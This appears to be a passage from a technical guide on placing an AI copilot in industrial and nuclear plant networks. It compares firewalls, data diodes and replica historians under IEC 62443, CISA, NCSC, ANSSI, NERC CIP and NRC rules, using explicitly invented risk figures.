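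For the detailed assessment, suppose the company tolerates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that an attacker sends the reactor a false command. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10 chance per year that an attacker takes over the copilot's computer. From there, the attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of taking over the replica, and then a 1 in 50 chance of getting through the plant-side firewall. With these invented figures, the risk is:

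- 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/50 = 1 in 5,000 per year

That is tolerable, but the figure no longer holds if the same administrator's password opens both the replica and the firewall. An attacker who obtains that password gets past both, and the risk rises to 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 100, which is ten times what the company tolerates. The company could give the two devices different passwords and different administrators, or it could replace the plant-side firewall with a diode, which no password can open. Either would count as an additional countermeasure under step 5.

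### The same copilot in the supervisory zone

Now suppose the operators ask for the copilot on the computers they already use. The company installs it in the supervisory zone, where it can read the historian directly. The copilot no longer needs the replica, but it still needs the language model, so the company adds a two-way conduit to the drawing between the supervisory zone and the cloud.

The first risk assessment gives a different result for each zone. If the copilot's computer is in the business zone, an intruder on it must cross another boundary to do anything worse than steal data and falsify answers. If it is in the supervisory zone, the intruder is on the same network as the computers that command the reactor.

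The detailed assessment changes as well. The conduit from the supervisory zone to the controllers has to carry set points, because operators send them all day. A firewall there can accept them only from the operators' computers, but an intruder in the same zone can try to take over one of those computers or imitate it. If this works half the time, the risk is:

- 1/10 × 1/2 = 1 in 20 per year

| | Copilot in the business zone | Copilot in the supervisory zone |
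|---|---|---|
| Plant data come from | The replica | The plant's own historian |
| Zone that borders on the cloud AI | Business | Supervisory |
| Barriers between its computer and the controllers | Replica server and plant-side firewall | A filter that has to let set points through |
| Yearly chance of a false command (invented figures) | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 20 |

The move has made the risk 250 times higher than it was, which is 50 times what the company tolerates. The company could reasonably respond by raising the supervisory zone's target to SL 3, which would add requirements for island mode and fail close, but neither would stop an intruder who is already inside. A diode between the supervisory zone and the DMZ wouldn't help either, because the copilot is now on the plant's side of it. The company can't put a diode on the new cloud conduit, because the model's answers have to come back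 through it.

Running the language model on a computer in the plant would remove the cloud conduit. If that cut the chance of a takeover from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50 per year, the risk would be 1/50 × 1/2, or 1 in 100, which is much lower but still ten times too high.

A better answer follows from step 3, which recommends a separate zone for devices that connect through external networks. A copilot that calls a cloud model is such a device. The company can put it in its own zone, feed that zone from the plant through a diode, and place a screen from that zone in the control room. Operators can then use the copilot where they work, and its answers can come back from the cloud without entering the supervisory zone. However, operators have to look at a second screen and type any new set point themselves.

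### Do layered models still fit?

Some engineers think this zoning describes plants that no longer exist. They mainly criticise the Purdue model, which traditionally lets data move only between neighbouring levels. Automation World's *Is the Purdue Model Still Relevant?* points out that sensor data can now go straight from Level 0 to Level 5. OT Security Notes' *Purdue model limitations* (2026), from a university course, gives examples such as suppliers' monitoring dashboards, predictive maintenance in the cloud, and gateways that bypass the hierarchy. According to Trend Micro's *S4x23 Review*, an architect from Amazon's cloud business described a near future in which any component can connect to any other.

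Brad Hegrat and Joel Langill debated the model at the S4 security conference in 2019. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, Hegrat said the model was essentially dead because "convergence killed it". Langill conceded that it was probably dead as a network architecture but still valued it as a description of how the parts of a plant fit together.

Defenders mostly make the same argument as Langill. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance says people often misread the hierarchy as physical, when its levels describe functions. A program that schedules production has the same function in a basement as in a distant data centre. SANS Institute's *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures* adds that the core of a plant hasn't changed, since sensors and actuators still connect to controllers that pass data up a chain of systems.

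A Level 3 function can keep its Purdue label when it moves to the cloud, but the label doesn't show that its data now cross the internet. Zones work better here because a company can define them by location, access and responsibility as well as by function. For example, a vibration sensor on the reactor's cooling pump may have its own mobile connection to the supplier's cloud. On a Purdue diagram, that connection skips several levels. Under Part 3-2, the sensor is a wireless device with an external connection, so it gets a separate zone with a conduit to the cloud and none to the controllers. That description works well as long as the sensor only measures.

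A box that measures vibration, runs a small AI model and also adjusts the pump's speed is harder to place. It combines functions that used to belong in different zones, and nobody can put a firewall between them inside the box. The company would have to treat the whole box, including its cloud connection, as part of the control zone, or buy separate boxes for monitoring and control.

Another approach, zero trust, replaces trust based on a computer's location with explicit checks on each user and device. ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Zero Trust Outcomes Using ISA/IEC 62443 Standards* notes that some people consider it a new name for network segmentation and least privilege. Zero trust would suit a copilot well because every request would need its own authorization. But a plain Modbus controller can't make such checks, so something in front of it must, which amounts to a zone boundary.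 Control's *IEC 62443 and zero trust* argues that the standard's foundational requirements should stay as they are, although Part 3-3 dates from 2013.

The standards committee has accepted part of the criticism. In December 2025, IEC (2025) published PAS 62443-1-6, a specification on applying the series to the industrial internet of things, meaning plant devices with their own network connections. In it, IEC acknowledges that much of the series was written before these devices became widespread, and that one device may now combine functions from several zones while cloud services take over functions that a single device used to perform. IEC therefore keeps zones and conduits but defines them virtually as well as physically.

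The specification covers cloud services in general, not AI specifically. It addresses the division of responsibility between a cloud supplier and its customer, and the importance of contracts. Both matter for the chemical plant's cloud AI zone, where the company can set a target of SL 2 for confidentiality but the supplier runs the servers. The company therefore depends on the contract and on whatever evidence the supplier agrees to provide. The detailed rules may change during the copilot's lifetime, because the committee is revising parts of the series and IEC automatically withdraws specifications of this type after four years.

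## What security agencies and grid rules ask of links out of a plant

IEC 62443 leaves the choice between a firewall and a data diode to the plant's owner, and outside the nuclear industry most security agencies and regulators do the same. The US and British guidance is voluntary. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, publishes more detailed measures, which are binding only where a regulation requires them. The binding cybersecurity standards for the North American power grid don't require a diode either, but they impose fewer requirements on systems that nobody can reach from outside, and diode vendors use this as a selling point.

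### The 2025 guidance on AI

The joint guidance that CISA and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025 is the only one of these documents written specifically for AI in OT. CISA states that following the guidance is voluntary.

The agencies' main advice about the network is to push data out of the plant, so that the AI system has no persistent access to OT. They prefer exporting only the measurements or summaries the tool needs. Where data continue to the business network, they recommend "one-way transfer patterns and audited staging buffers". A staging buffer holds data between two networks, and a replica historian that logs every query would serve as one.

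A data diode fits this advice well, but the agencies don't require one for using AI. They also accept "brokered" designs, in which an intermediary passes the data on, and they want new connections to go through the plant's existing DMZ. A replica between two well-configured firewalls is therefore consistent with the guidance.

The agencies say that language models typically work at Purdue Levels 4 and 5, which describes current practice and doesn't rule out other placements. They warn much more strongly that such models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions, and a diode does nothing to prevent this. If an operator overrides a furnace alarm because the copilot flagged it as false, the model has in effect made a safety decision, even though no packet travelled back to the plant.

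They also advise owners to ask, before buying, whether a supplier's product can run on the company's premises, or without continuous access to the supplier's cloud. The answer determines whether the tool could run inside a plant whose only link is an outbound diode.

### When general OT guidance recommends hardware

NIST's 2023 guide, which advises on DMZs and firewalls, is voluntary for private companies. Britain's NCSC is more specific about historians and recommends copying the plant's historian to a second one in the DMZ through a secure one-way transfer, with no inbound connections from the business network. Business software then queries the copy through a web interface with strong authentication.

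However, NCSC calls its principles goals rather than minimum requirements, and the one-way transfer can be as simple as UDP with firewall rules. Companies "may wish to consider" hardware controls for high-threat or high-risk environments, which would include the refinery furnace but probably not the bottling line.

NCSC also gives a reason for buying a diode that has little to do with AI. During a cyberattack, staff may be able to keep exporting data through the diode while they cut the plant's other links. With ordinary firewalls, the safest response to ransomware spreading through the company's offices may be to cut every link, which also leaves head office and the copilot without current data. NCSC recommends planning in advance for isolating the plant and identifying the data flows whose loss could create unsafe conditions or have a national impact.

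CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (April 2026) lists four common tools for separating OT networks: data diodes, firewalls, secure gateways and jump hosts (guarded computers that remote administrators have to pass through). CISA and its partners describe OT traffic as "primarily unidirectional" because plants push data out and keep inbound connections to a minimum. They are contrasting OT with office networks, not requiring every link to be one-way.

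They also warn against relying on separation alone. People bridge air gaps, often with USB drives, and misconfigure virtual networks, so even a controller behind a diode benefits from a password. The guide therefore advises against buying equipment whose security depends entirely on isolation.

Vendors sometimes present advice as a requirement. OPSWAT's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology* is subtitled "What the New CISA Guide Requires of Your Security Architecture", but the guide offers considerations and recommendations, mainly for US government organisations, and private plants are not obliged to follow it.

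### France's four classes

ANSSI comes closer to prescribing hardware. Its *Cybersecurity of Industrial Control Systems* (2025) sorts industrial systems into four classes by the worst harm a cyberattack could cause, whereas the IEC security levels describe the attacker. The companion volume, *La cybersécurité des systèmes industriels* (2025), lists the measures for each class.

| Class | Examples of the worst consequence | Export to the business network |
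|---|---|---|
| 1 | An injury that needs medical treatment, or serious effects on 10,000 people | One-way flow through a firewall |
| 2 | A permanent disability, or serious effects on 100,000 people | One-way flow, controlled at least by a firewall |
| 3 | One death, or serious effects on 1 million people | One-way flow, controlled at least by a unidirectional gateway |
| 4 | Several deaths, or serious effects on 10 million people | One-way flow, with an ANSSI-qualified diode as an option |

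The most severe consequence determines the class. At the chemical plant in the previous section, a toxic release might kill several people (level 4), force an evacuation (level 3) and disrupt only the local economy (level 1). The reactor's control system would then be in class 4. Purely electromechanical containment can lower the class if it limits what a cyberattack could do. Staff can also classify parts of a site separately, so the plant's packaging line might be in class 1 or 2.

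Even in class 4, a diode isn't strictly compulsory. ANSSI says a qualified diode "can" control the flow, and its table of minimum functions lists an alternative: a one-way function, a check on the source of the data, and a protocol break. In a protocol break, a device ends one connection and rebuilds the data in another format, much as a gateway's proxies do. The wording is oddly firmer for class 3, where a unidirectional gateway "must" control the flow. Class 3 measures generally apply to class 4 too, so the gateway is presumably the minimum for both.

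Buyers also need to check how ANSSI defines its terms. It describes a unidirectional gateway as, for example, a device with a transfer point on each side, and it lists gateways and diodes as separate solutions. A product could therefore count as a gateway in France without containing a diode. For class 2, a firewall that tracks connections is enough, though it still lets replies in. In these classes, "one-way" describes the intended direction of data flow and doesn't guarantee that nothing can travel back.

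The rule for inbound traffic is much stricter. ANSSI says companies should allow no data to flow from the business network to a class 4 system. Under this rule, an office copilot couldn't send a set point to the controller, even with an engineer's approval. For classes 2 and 3, ANSSI allows inbound data after several checks.

Older articles and sales material may refer to ANSSI's 2014 scheme, which had only three classes, with class 3 the highest. The old method also considered how likely an attack was. This was circular, because adding protection made an attack less likely, which lowered the system's class and the protection it was supposed to have. Too many systems also ended up in class 3. ANSSI now leaves likelihood to the separate risk analysis.

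The current method can put small sites in a high class. Suppose a water company has 200 identical pumping stations that each serve 10,000 people. One station alone would be in class 1. But an attack that works on one would probably work on all, and ANSSI tells companies to add up the effects. Together the stations serve 2 million people, which puts them in class 3 and raises the minimum for the export link from a firewall to a unidirectional gateway.

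### How the grid standards define a connection

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and the US energy regulator, FERC, approves them and makes them mandatory for US power companies. Companies first rate the computer systems that the high-voltage grid depends on as high, medium or low impact. They then work through tables of requirements that show which systems each requirement applies to.

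A row may apply to all medium-impact systems, or only to those with "external routable connectivity". NERC's glossary defines this as the ability to access a system from outside its security perimeter over a "bi-directional routable protocol connection". A routable protocol, such as the internet protocol (IP), can carry data from one network to another.

Suppose a power station has a medium-impact turbine control system and sends data to a replica historian that a copilot queries. If a firewall connects the control system's network to the replica's, the control system normally has external routable connectivity, even if the firewall allows only outbound connections, because replies can come back through it. If the station replaces the firewall with a diode and has no other link, nobody can reach the control system from outside, so the requirements that depend on external routable connectivity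 no longer apply.

The definition of an electronic access point is less helpful to diode buyers. It covers an interface on the perimeter that allows routable communication between devices inside and outside, and it doesn't require the communication to run both ways. An auditor could argue that a port sending IP packets through a diode still counts. A company that wants to use a diode to reduce its duties should settle this with its auditor before buying one.

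These definitions are changing. In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 modified CIP standards, four new definitions and 18 modified ones. They take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). NERC's *Cyber Security* (2023), a draft explanation that isn't itself enforceable, gives the reasoning behind the new perimeter standard, CIP-005-8. The standard's drafters wanted to allow zero-trust designs, so it no longer prescribes where on the network a company has to control communication. An access point at the network's edge is still a valid option.

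### Counting the requirements a diode removes

Diode vendors often advertise how many CIP requirements their products remove. Readers can use the draft explanation to check such a claim for CIP-005-8, whose first two requirements have 13 parts. The table covers the case where the power station's diode replaces a firewall on its only network link to the outside.

| Part | What the company has to do | Effect of the diode |
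|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Protect every high- and medium-impact system with a perimeter | None, since this applies even to isolated networks |
| 1.2 | Allow only necessary communication and record the reason for it | No longer applies |
| 1.3 | Protect the management interfaces of equipment that separates systems | Still applies to the remaining switches, firewalls and shared servers |
| 1.4 | Control dial-up connections | None, since a modem is a separate route |
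| 1.5 | Detect malicious traffic entering or leaving the perimeter | Debatable, because exported data still leave |
| 1.6 | Protect data on links between sites that share one perimeter | None |
| 2.1–2.7 | Control remote access, for example with an intermediate computer and multi-factor authentication | Nothing left to control if nobody can log in remotely |

With the diode, part 1.2 and the seven parts about remote access no longer apply, so a salesperson could truthfully advertise a reduction of more than 60% (8 of 13 parts). But if the station had already banned remote access, those seven parts required no work anyway, and the diode eliminates the work for only 1 of 13 parts, or about 8%. If the turbine's supplier still needs a two-way link for remote support, the control system keeps its external routable connectivity and the diode doesn't reduce the work at all.

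The figure would be different for the full set of CIP standards, because other standards also have rows that depend on external routable connectivity. A vendor's total is only meaningful if the vendor states the version of the standards, the impact level of the systems, and the plant's connections before and after. Requirements also differ greatly in how much work they cause, so removing one that needs daily attention could save more work than removing five that need a signature once a year.

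A forgotten connection can also bring back rules that a diode would otherwise remove. NERC's drafters give the example of a digital substation relay whose only port is serial, an older type of connection that doesn't use IP. If a converter links that port to an IP network so that engineers can log in from elsewhere, the remote access rules apply to the relay, even if the historian's link has a diode.

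### When the replica shares a server with the control system

Many companies run several virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, on one physical server. A power company might save money by running its control system and the copilot's replica historian on the same server, with a diode on the network path between them. The network diagram would look correct, but the two virtual machines would share a processor and memory.

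NERC's drafters worry about side-channel attacks, in which one program learns about another by observing how their shared hardware behaves. Under their proposal, a virtual machine that shares a processor or memory with a high- or medium-impact system becomes a "protected cyber asset", which has to be inside a security perimeter and meet many of the same requirements as the control system. These restrictions would make a replica on such a machine much less useful, since its purpose is to let people and software outside the perimeter run queries.

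The company can avoid this by assigning the two virtual machines to separate pools of processors and memory, with rules that keep them from running on the same physical server. Buying a separate server for the replica is simpler and easier to show to an auditor.

### Low-impact sites

Small substations and power stations often fall into the low-impact group, which has fewer duties, though these are growing. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved another standard, CIP-003-11, which requires companies to detect malicious communications to or between sites that have low-impact systems with external routable connectivity. FERC says this is meant to reduce the risk that attackers compromise these systems.

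For a small site that only sends out measurements, a diode could remove the connectivity that triggers the new duty, so the company might not need monitoring equipment there. Most of that benefit disappears if technicians log in to the site remotely, because they need a two-way link, which triggers the duty again. A company with hundreds of small sites would have to separate those that only report data from those that people also operate remotely before it could tell how many diodes would be worth buying.

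## How nuclear plants use one-way links under NRC guidance

A turbine control system follows different cybersecurity rules if its power station is nuclear. In 2010 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that its own rule covers turbines and other equipment outside the reactor if they can affect radiological safety. Until then, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's rules had covered those systems. The NRC's rule doesn't require data diodes, but *Concerns Pertaining to Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software) From High Safety* (Sampson, 2021), an internal NRC review, reports that every operating US power reactor has committed to one-way hardware between its protected networks and any outside network.

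### From a federal rule to a diode

The binding rule is section 73.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.54), which dates from March 2009, according to a timeline by Sandia National Laboratories (2026). It requires the owner of a power reactor to provide high assurance that it protects its digital systems adequately against cyberattacks. The rule covers systems that perform safety, security or emergency functions, and supporting equipment that could harm those functions if an attacker took it over. A digital device in any of these groups is a critical digital asset (CDA).

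The NRC describes one acceptable way to comply in Regulatory Guide 5.71, first issued in January 2010. NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), a draft revision of that guide, includes the usual notice that such guides are not regulations and that owners may use other methods they can justify. The NRC also accepts NEI 08-09, a template from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association.

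The owner then writes a cybersecurity plan for the NRC to approve, and approval can turn a recommendation into an obligation. Under 10 CFR 50.54(p), the owner needs the NRC's approval before making any change that reduces the plan's effectiveness. If the approved plan includes a diode, the owner can't simply replace it with a firewall.

An owner who wants a firewall from the start also has to justify the choice. The original guide's list of technical controls includes hardware enforcement of one-way links. According to the 2022 draft, an owner who leaves out a control should analyse the possible attacks and document that the alternative protects at least as well. This is hard to show for a firewall because an intruder can change its rules remotely.

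### Level 4 is the most protected

The guide's model architecture has five nested defensive levels. The NRC compares them to the physical areas of a nuclear site, though the levels and areas don't always match.

| NRC defensive level | Comparable physical area | How data may leave for the next level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Vital area, which holds the equipment that protects the public from radiation | One way only |
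| 3 | Protected area, behind the guarded fence | One way only |
| 2 | The rest of the owner's site | Through a device that enforces the security policy, such as a firewall |
| 1 | Company offices | Through a device that enforces the security policy |
| 0 | Public areas and the internet | – |

Level 4 holds the critical digital assets (CDAs) for safety and security functions and the equipment that supports them. Where the architecture requires one-way data flow, the NRC prefers hardware that enforces it, such as a diode. It warns that a diode alone does not meet the rule's requirement for several layers of defence.

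The NRC published the final version of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1, on 3 February 2023 (Gavrilas, 2023, *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*). In *Proposed Classifications of Remote Operations for Nuclear Reactors*, a study from Idaho National Laboratory, Oncken, Chwasz and colleagues (2025) write that the guide recommends that data flow only outwards from the most protected level, through a device such as a data diode. They add that a plant may also need one-way flow at the next boundary, depending on which systems it has put in each level.

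The 2022 draft relaxed one rule in the model. The original guide prohibited devices in a lower level from starting communication with devices in a higher one. In the draft, the NRC told owners to deny such communication by default and to support each exception with a full justification and a risk analysis. The change makes little difference between Levels 4, 3 and 2, because the one-way links would block a request from a lower level anyway. It probably matters more for CDAs in the outer levels, such as some emergency equipment.

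A CDA can also have no digital connections, and the NRC counts this as a way to meet many of the rule's requirements. Such a device can still send out a reading over an ordinary wire whose voltage represents a temperature. A copilot would then have that reading but none of the device's logs or settings.

To check all this, staff should trace every connection into and out of each critical digital asset (CDA) to its endpoint. If a cable disappears into a wall, they can test it electrically. Anyone who installs a diode needs to do the same check at the boundary, but the NRC wants it done for every CDA.

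### Five meanings of "Level 4"

The NRC's numbering is easy to confuse with the other schemes that plants use.

| Scheme | What the number describes | What a 4 means |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue model | Layer of the plant's network | Business systems |
| NRC defensive levels | Strength of protection | The most protected systems |
| IAEA security levels | Strength of protection, counted the other way | The second least protected systems |
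| IEC 62443 security levels | Strength of the attacker | The strongest attacker |
| ANSSI classes | Worst possible harm | Several deaths, for example |

CISA places language models at Purdue Levels 4 and 5. The NRC numbers its levels in the opposite direction, so an engineer who applied CISA's advice using the NRC's numbering would put the language model alongside the reactor protection system.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes guidance for its member states and numbers its levels from 1, the most protected, to 5, so NRC Level 4 corresponds roughly to IAEA Level 1, and NRC Level 3 to IAEA Level 2. The match is looser at the outer end because the IAEA treats everything outside the site as an extra, unnumbered level, as Herdes, White and colleagues (2021) explain in *Defensive Computer Security Architectures for Facilities with Radioactive Materials*. They also note that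 some other countries have adopted the NRC's numbering, so a supplier who sells abroad can't assume that customers there use the IAEA's.

The IAEA's recommendations are close to the NRC's. The IAEA also advises one-way data flow out of the most protected level. It divides each level into zones, much as IEC 62443 does, and data may flow in one or both directions between two zones of the same level.

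The IAEA's guidance also ranks the effects of an attack on a system by severity. The worst is a change that nobody notices, followed by strange behaviour that operators can see, and then outright failure. This order makes sense for a reactor because operators have procedures for a failed instrument but may trust one that gives plausible but wrong readings.

### Where an AI tool can sit

Suppose an engineer at a nuclear plant wants a copilot to judge whether a bearing is wearing out in one of the reactor's emergency cooling pumps. The pump's sensors and controller are in Level 4. The readings can cross one diode to a replica historian in Level 3 and a second diode to another replica in Level 2.

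| Copilot's level | Where it gets the readings | Can it use a cloud model? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Directly from plant systems | No | The copilot's computer becomes part of the most protected network |
| 3 | A replica behind one diode | No, because the answers can't come back in | The model has to run on site, on a network that may hold other CDAs |
| 2 | A replica behind two diodes | Yes, through a firewall | The copilot can see only what the plant exports |
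| 1 or 0 | The replica in Level 2, or a further copy | Yes | Plant data leave the site |

Level 2 is the obvious choice for a tool that depends on a cloud model. A plant that wants to keep the data on site could run a smaller model in Level 2 or Level 3.

The second diode adds little delay. The system must collect each value, send it across a link and write it to a replica a second time. Under the earlier delay budget, this adds 2 seconds in the quick arrangement, raising the age of a value from 4 to 6 seconds, and 16 seconds in the slow one, raising it from 81 to 97.

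Long gaps take more manual work. Suppose the first link is down from 22:00 until 04:00, and at 08:00 an engineer recovers the two hours before midnight by hand. The values reach the replica in Level 3, but the second link, using OPSWAT's default settings, automatically resends only the period from 04:00 to 07:30. The recovered hours don't reach the copilot until someone starts a second backfill by hand.

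The strongest practical argument for the diode is that a two-way connection between the copilot's computer and the pump's controller would require the plant to protect both to the same standard. The NRC's rule requires this because a digital device with a network path to a CDA could help an attacker reach it. For the copilot's computer, that could mean locked cabinets, background checks for the people who maintain it, and a security analysis of every software update. A cloud service that changes its model every few weeks could hardly comply. Oncken and colleagues conclude that computers that only receive monitoring data through a one-way device should not count as CDAs, so the diode makes the copilot possible as well as safer.

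This reasoning has a limit, because the rule also covers support systems that could harm a safety function if an attacker took them over. If operators depended on the copilot's answers to run emergency equipment, an inspector could reasonably argue that the copilot had become such a system, regardless of the hardware isolating it.

Nuclear companies already export data in this way. Oncken and colleagues say US nuclear companies commonly send information from security CDAs to a company-wide security operations centre. This is probably the closest established model for an AI tool that monitors several plants at once. The NRC receives live data from plant computers during an emergency through its Emergency Response Data System. The IAEA collects data remotely to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material. Purdue University's reactor, which has both a digital twin and a language-model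 assistant, is a weaker precedent because it is a research reactor, and 73.54 applies to power reactors.

A centre that only monitors doesn't have to meet the NRC's requirements for fences and guards unless it collects safeguards information, the NRC's legal category for sensitive details of how a site protects itself. Such details could easily end up in a copilot's document library, for example in a maintenance record for the alarm system, so plant staff should filter documents as carefully as they choose tags.

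### The advisers who wanted a requirement

The NRC preferred hardware, but its independent technical advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, wanted it required. In *Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software) From High Safety to Lower Safety* (2021), a letter to the NRC's chairman, the committee asked that staff accept only one-way hardware between systems of high and lower safety significance, and that they check this while reviewing a reactor's design.

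The committee's main concern was timing. The NRC reviews a reactor's design first and its cybersecurity plan later, when the owner applies for an operating licence. By then the manufacturer may be ready to build the control system or already be installing it. Adding a diode at that stage could require a licence amendment, which would take time and money.

The committee's case against security software was more mixed. It made a good point that constant updates would disturb critical systems. It also argued that such software stops only attacks that somebody has already seen. But a firewall that allows only a short list of commands can also block new attacks, so this objection applies much better to virus scanners than to firewalls.

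The letter cites three incidents, none involving a reactor: an intruder who changed a chemical setting in a Florida city's water system, a break-in at the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, and a backdoor in a widely used firewall. The backdoor is the most relevant because the security device itself let attackers in.

NRC staff had already refused a similar request in 2020, saying that guidance for reviewers can't impose design requirements. The committee replied that applicants would still be free to choose the device. It also pointed out that the designers of two recent reactors, NuScale and APR-1400, had adopted one-way hardware voluntarily.

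The chairman ordered a review, and a team of six NRC employees reported its findings in June 2021. Sampson reports that the team found no gap in the regulations. Operating reactors had all committed to one-way hardware, which protects functions that are all on one site. But the team thought this hardware might not suit new reactors that their owners want to run remotely or autonomously, and that requiring it could force the NRC to grant exemptions later. The team also argued that an earlier cybersecurity review would add cost without adding security, because the finished plant has to comply with 73.54 anyway.

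The team concluded that mandating the hardware would not increase protection. This is convincing for existing plants, which already have it. But the team's own argument implies that a mandate would matter for new plants, because some designers might otherwise choose something else. The real disagreement is whether a mandate would make new plants safer or just prevent their construction, and neither document contains evidence that could settle it.

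The committee got some of what it wanted. The team recommended restoring an example that staff had removed from the reviewers' guidance, apparently during routine editing. Under that example, a designer who uses one-way output from a safety system can leave failures in the less important systems out of one part of the safety assessment. Using a diode therefore shortens the review, and the grid standards offer a similar incentive. The team also wanted the guides on safety computers and on cybersecurity to refer to each other, so that designers would learn early what an operating licence requires. Gavrilas confirms that the 2023 revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71 includes these references.

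### New reactors under 10 CFR 73.110

In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a separate licensing framework for new designs that covers many types of reactor. NRC's *Regulatory Guide 5.96* (2026) followed the same month. An owner licensed under Part 53 can choose between 10 CFR 73.54 and a newer cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.110.

The older rule starts from a list of critical devices, while 73.110 starts from two results that a cyberattack must not cause. One is a release of radioactive material that exposes people outside the site to more than the permitted dose. The other is the failure of digital systems that the site's physical security depends on, such as alarms and locks. A design with stronger natural safety may need less cybersecurity.

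In June 2026 the NRC released a draft revision of the guide, DG-5103, which would also cover plants licensed under the older frameworks. The NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) describes a three-tier analysis. The owner of a small reactor that can shut itself down and stay cool without power, computers or operators might want a cloud-based copilot.

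1. At the facility tier, the owner uses existing safety and security studies to ask whether any cyberattack could cause either result. If the reactor's passive cooling and its guards prevent both, the analysis can end here.
2. At the function tier, the owner looks for the routes an attacker could take to disable an important function. The aim is to remove routes altogether, for example with a data diode or a ban on wireless devices.
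3. At the system tier, the owner works out the detailed steps of any attack that is still possible and adds controls to the individual systems, such as intrusion detection.

Passing the first tier is harder than it sounds. In an NRC example, a supplier unknowingly delivers a digital calibration tool containing malicious code, and the tool then miscalibrates an analogue safety device that has no software of its own. The owner also has to check whether any later change to the plant, such as giving the copilot write access, invalidates the original conclusion.

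DG-5103 makes diodes optional, whereas the older Regulatory Guide 5.71 states a preference for hardware. For the most critical systems, the NRC wants the network to end at the room's walls. An ordinary cable to the office would extend the network beyond them, and diodes "may be used" to prevent this.

The draft is stricter about new technology. If a plant's network design supports remote operation, autonomous operation or artificial intelligence, the owner must use both the function-tier and system-tier analyses to confirm that the design is adequate. The draft doesn't distinguish between an AI system that runs the reactor and a copilot that reads exported data. The owner of the small reactor might therefore pass the first tier and still have to do the other two analyses because of the copilot. An applicant should settle this with NRC staff before spending money on either analysis.

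A diode would make those analyses much shorter, because it removes the wired route from the copilot to the plant. With a firewall, the owner would have to consider how an attacker could get through it and what would happen next. A diode may therefore still be the cheapest choice for a tool that only reads, even though DG-5103 makes it optional.

The NRC encourages plants to have a central security team monitor them, but it warns that the owner may have to analyse whether the team's connection gives an attacker a way in.

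### Five classes of remote operation

Some developers want to put small reactors at mines or in isolated towns, where a full staff of operators would cost too much, and run them from a distant control centre. Oncken and colleagues sort such plans into five classes by how much the centre can control. Each class includes the abilities of the classes before it.

| Class | What the centre can do | Example | Judgement under US rules |
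|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor only | View exported readings | Already in use |
| 2 | Send commands from a fixed list | Set the power to 80%, 90% or 100% | May be practical |
| 3 | Control equipment that doesn't affect safety | Start a pump in an ordinary water loop | May be practical |
| 4 | Control equipment that affects safety indirectly | Move the control rods to adjust power | Likely infeasible |
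| 5 | Control the safety systems | Operate emergency core cooling | Likely infeasible |

The classes describe human operators but apply equally well to AI. A copilot that only reads exported data belongs in Class 1, where a one-way device protects the plant. If the copilot can also choose and send a power level, the plant needs at least a Class 2 design.

In the study's example of Class 2, a command to run at 90% power travels like this:

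1. The centre sends the command over an encrypted connection to a computer at the plant, which passes it to a small controller. The controller checks whether the command is on the list.
2. The controller turns the command into an electric current. If 4 milliamps (mA) means 0% power and 20 mA means 100%, then 90% is 4 + 0.9 × 16 = 18.4 mA.
3. A second controller, inside the plant's control system, reads the current and checks the command again.
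4. If the reactor's present condition allows the change, a tested program at the plant adjusts the power.

An intruder who takes over the centre can change the current but can't send a file or log in to anything, because the wire carries only one number. At worst, the intruder could order power changes from the list at bad times. That could cost a lot of money, but the design keeps all safety systems separate from anything the centre can reach. The study suggests further protection, such as letting local operators override any remote command, or sending each command through three separate controllers and acting only if two agree. A physical key switch could prevent anyone from reprogramming the controllers remotely.

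This safety requires a very short list of permitted commands. To include a valve, the owner would have to show that opening or closing it is safe in every possible state of the plant, which the researchers consider unreasonable. The design also does not avoid the NRC's rule entirely. Most commands worth sending change the reactor's power, so the equipment that checks them would probably need protection under 73.54.

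Class 3 has no fixed list. Operators log in through a chain of guarded computers to a workstation at the plant, which they use to control individual pumps and valves. The plant keeps that workstation's zone separate from everything else. In the study's example, a data diode lets neighbouring plant systems send data into the zone but blocks anything coming back. This protects the rest of the plant from the remote connection, which is two-way by design.

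Classes 4 and 5 fail mainly because the whole path between the distant centre and the reactor would need protection. If a computer in the centre can operate a safety system, that computer and the communication link become as critical as the system itself, and no owner can post guards along hundreds of kilometres of cable. In Class 5, the centre's control room and transmission equipment would need the same physical protection as vital equipment at a reactor. A reactor site must have at least ten armed responders available at all times, along with barriers and intrusion alarms. Duplicating much of this at a second site would cancel the savings expected from remote operation.

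Oncken and colleagues interpret the final revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71 as ruling out remote control of critical digital assets in NRC Levels 4 and 3, while still allowing remote monitoring through data historians.

The judgement about Class 4 is less firm than the one about Class 5. Many existing reactors adjust their power by moving control rods, while a separate system drops the rods in an emergency. The researchers suggest that the distant computers might need less protection if they could only choose from a fixed list of power settings. The study also dates from August 2025, before the NRC finished Part 53. Under DG-5103, remote control is possible if the owner can show that an attacker couldn't use it to cause either of the two forbidden results. The owner of a reactor with very strong passive safety may be able to show this, though the burden of proof would be heavy.

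Autonomous reactors raise the same issue if their software depends on off-site computing. An AI system that runs entirely on site falls under the ordinary rules, although its complexity makes it harder to evaluate. If it relies on a distant data centre, the researchers treat it as remote operation, and its class depends on what it controls. A reactor whose control rods are moved by a cloud model would be in Class 4, even if the supplier calls it autonomous because no person gives it orders.

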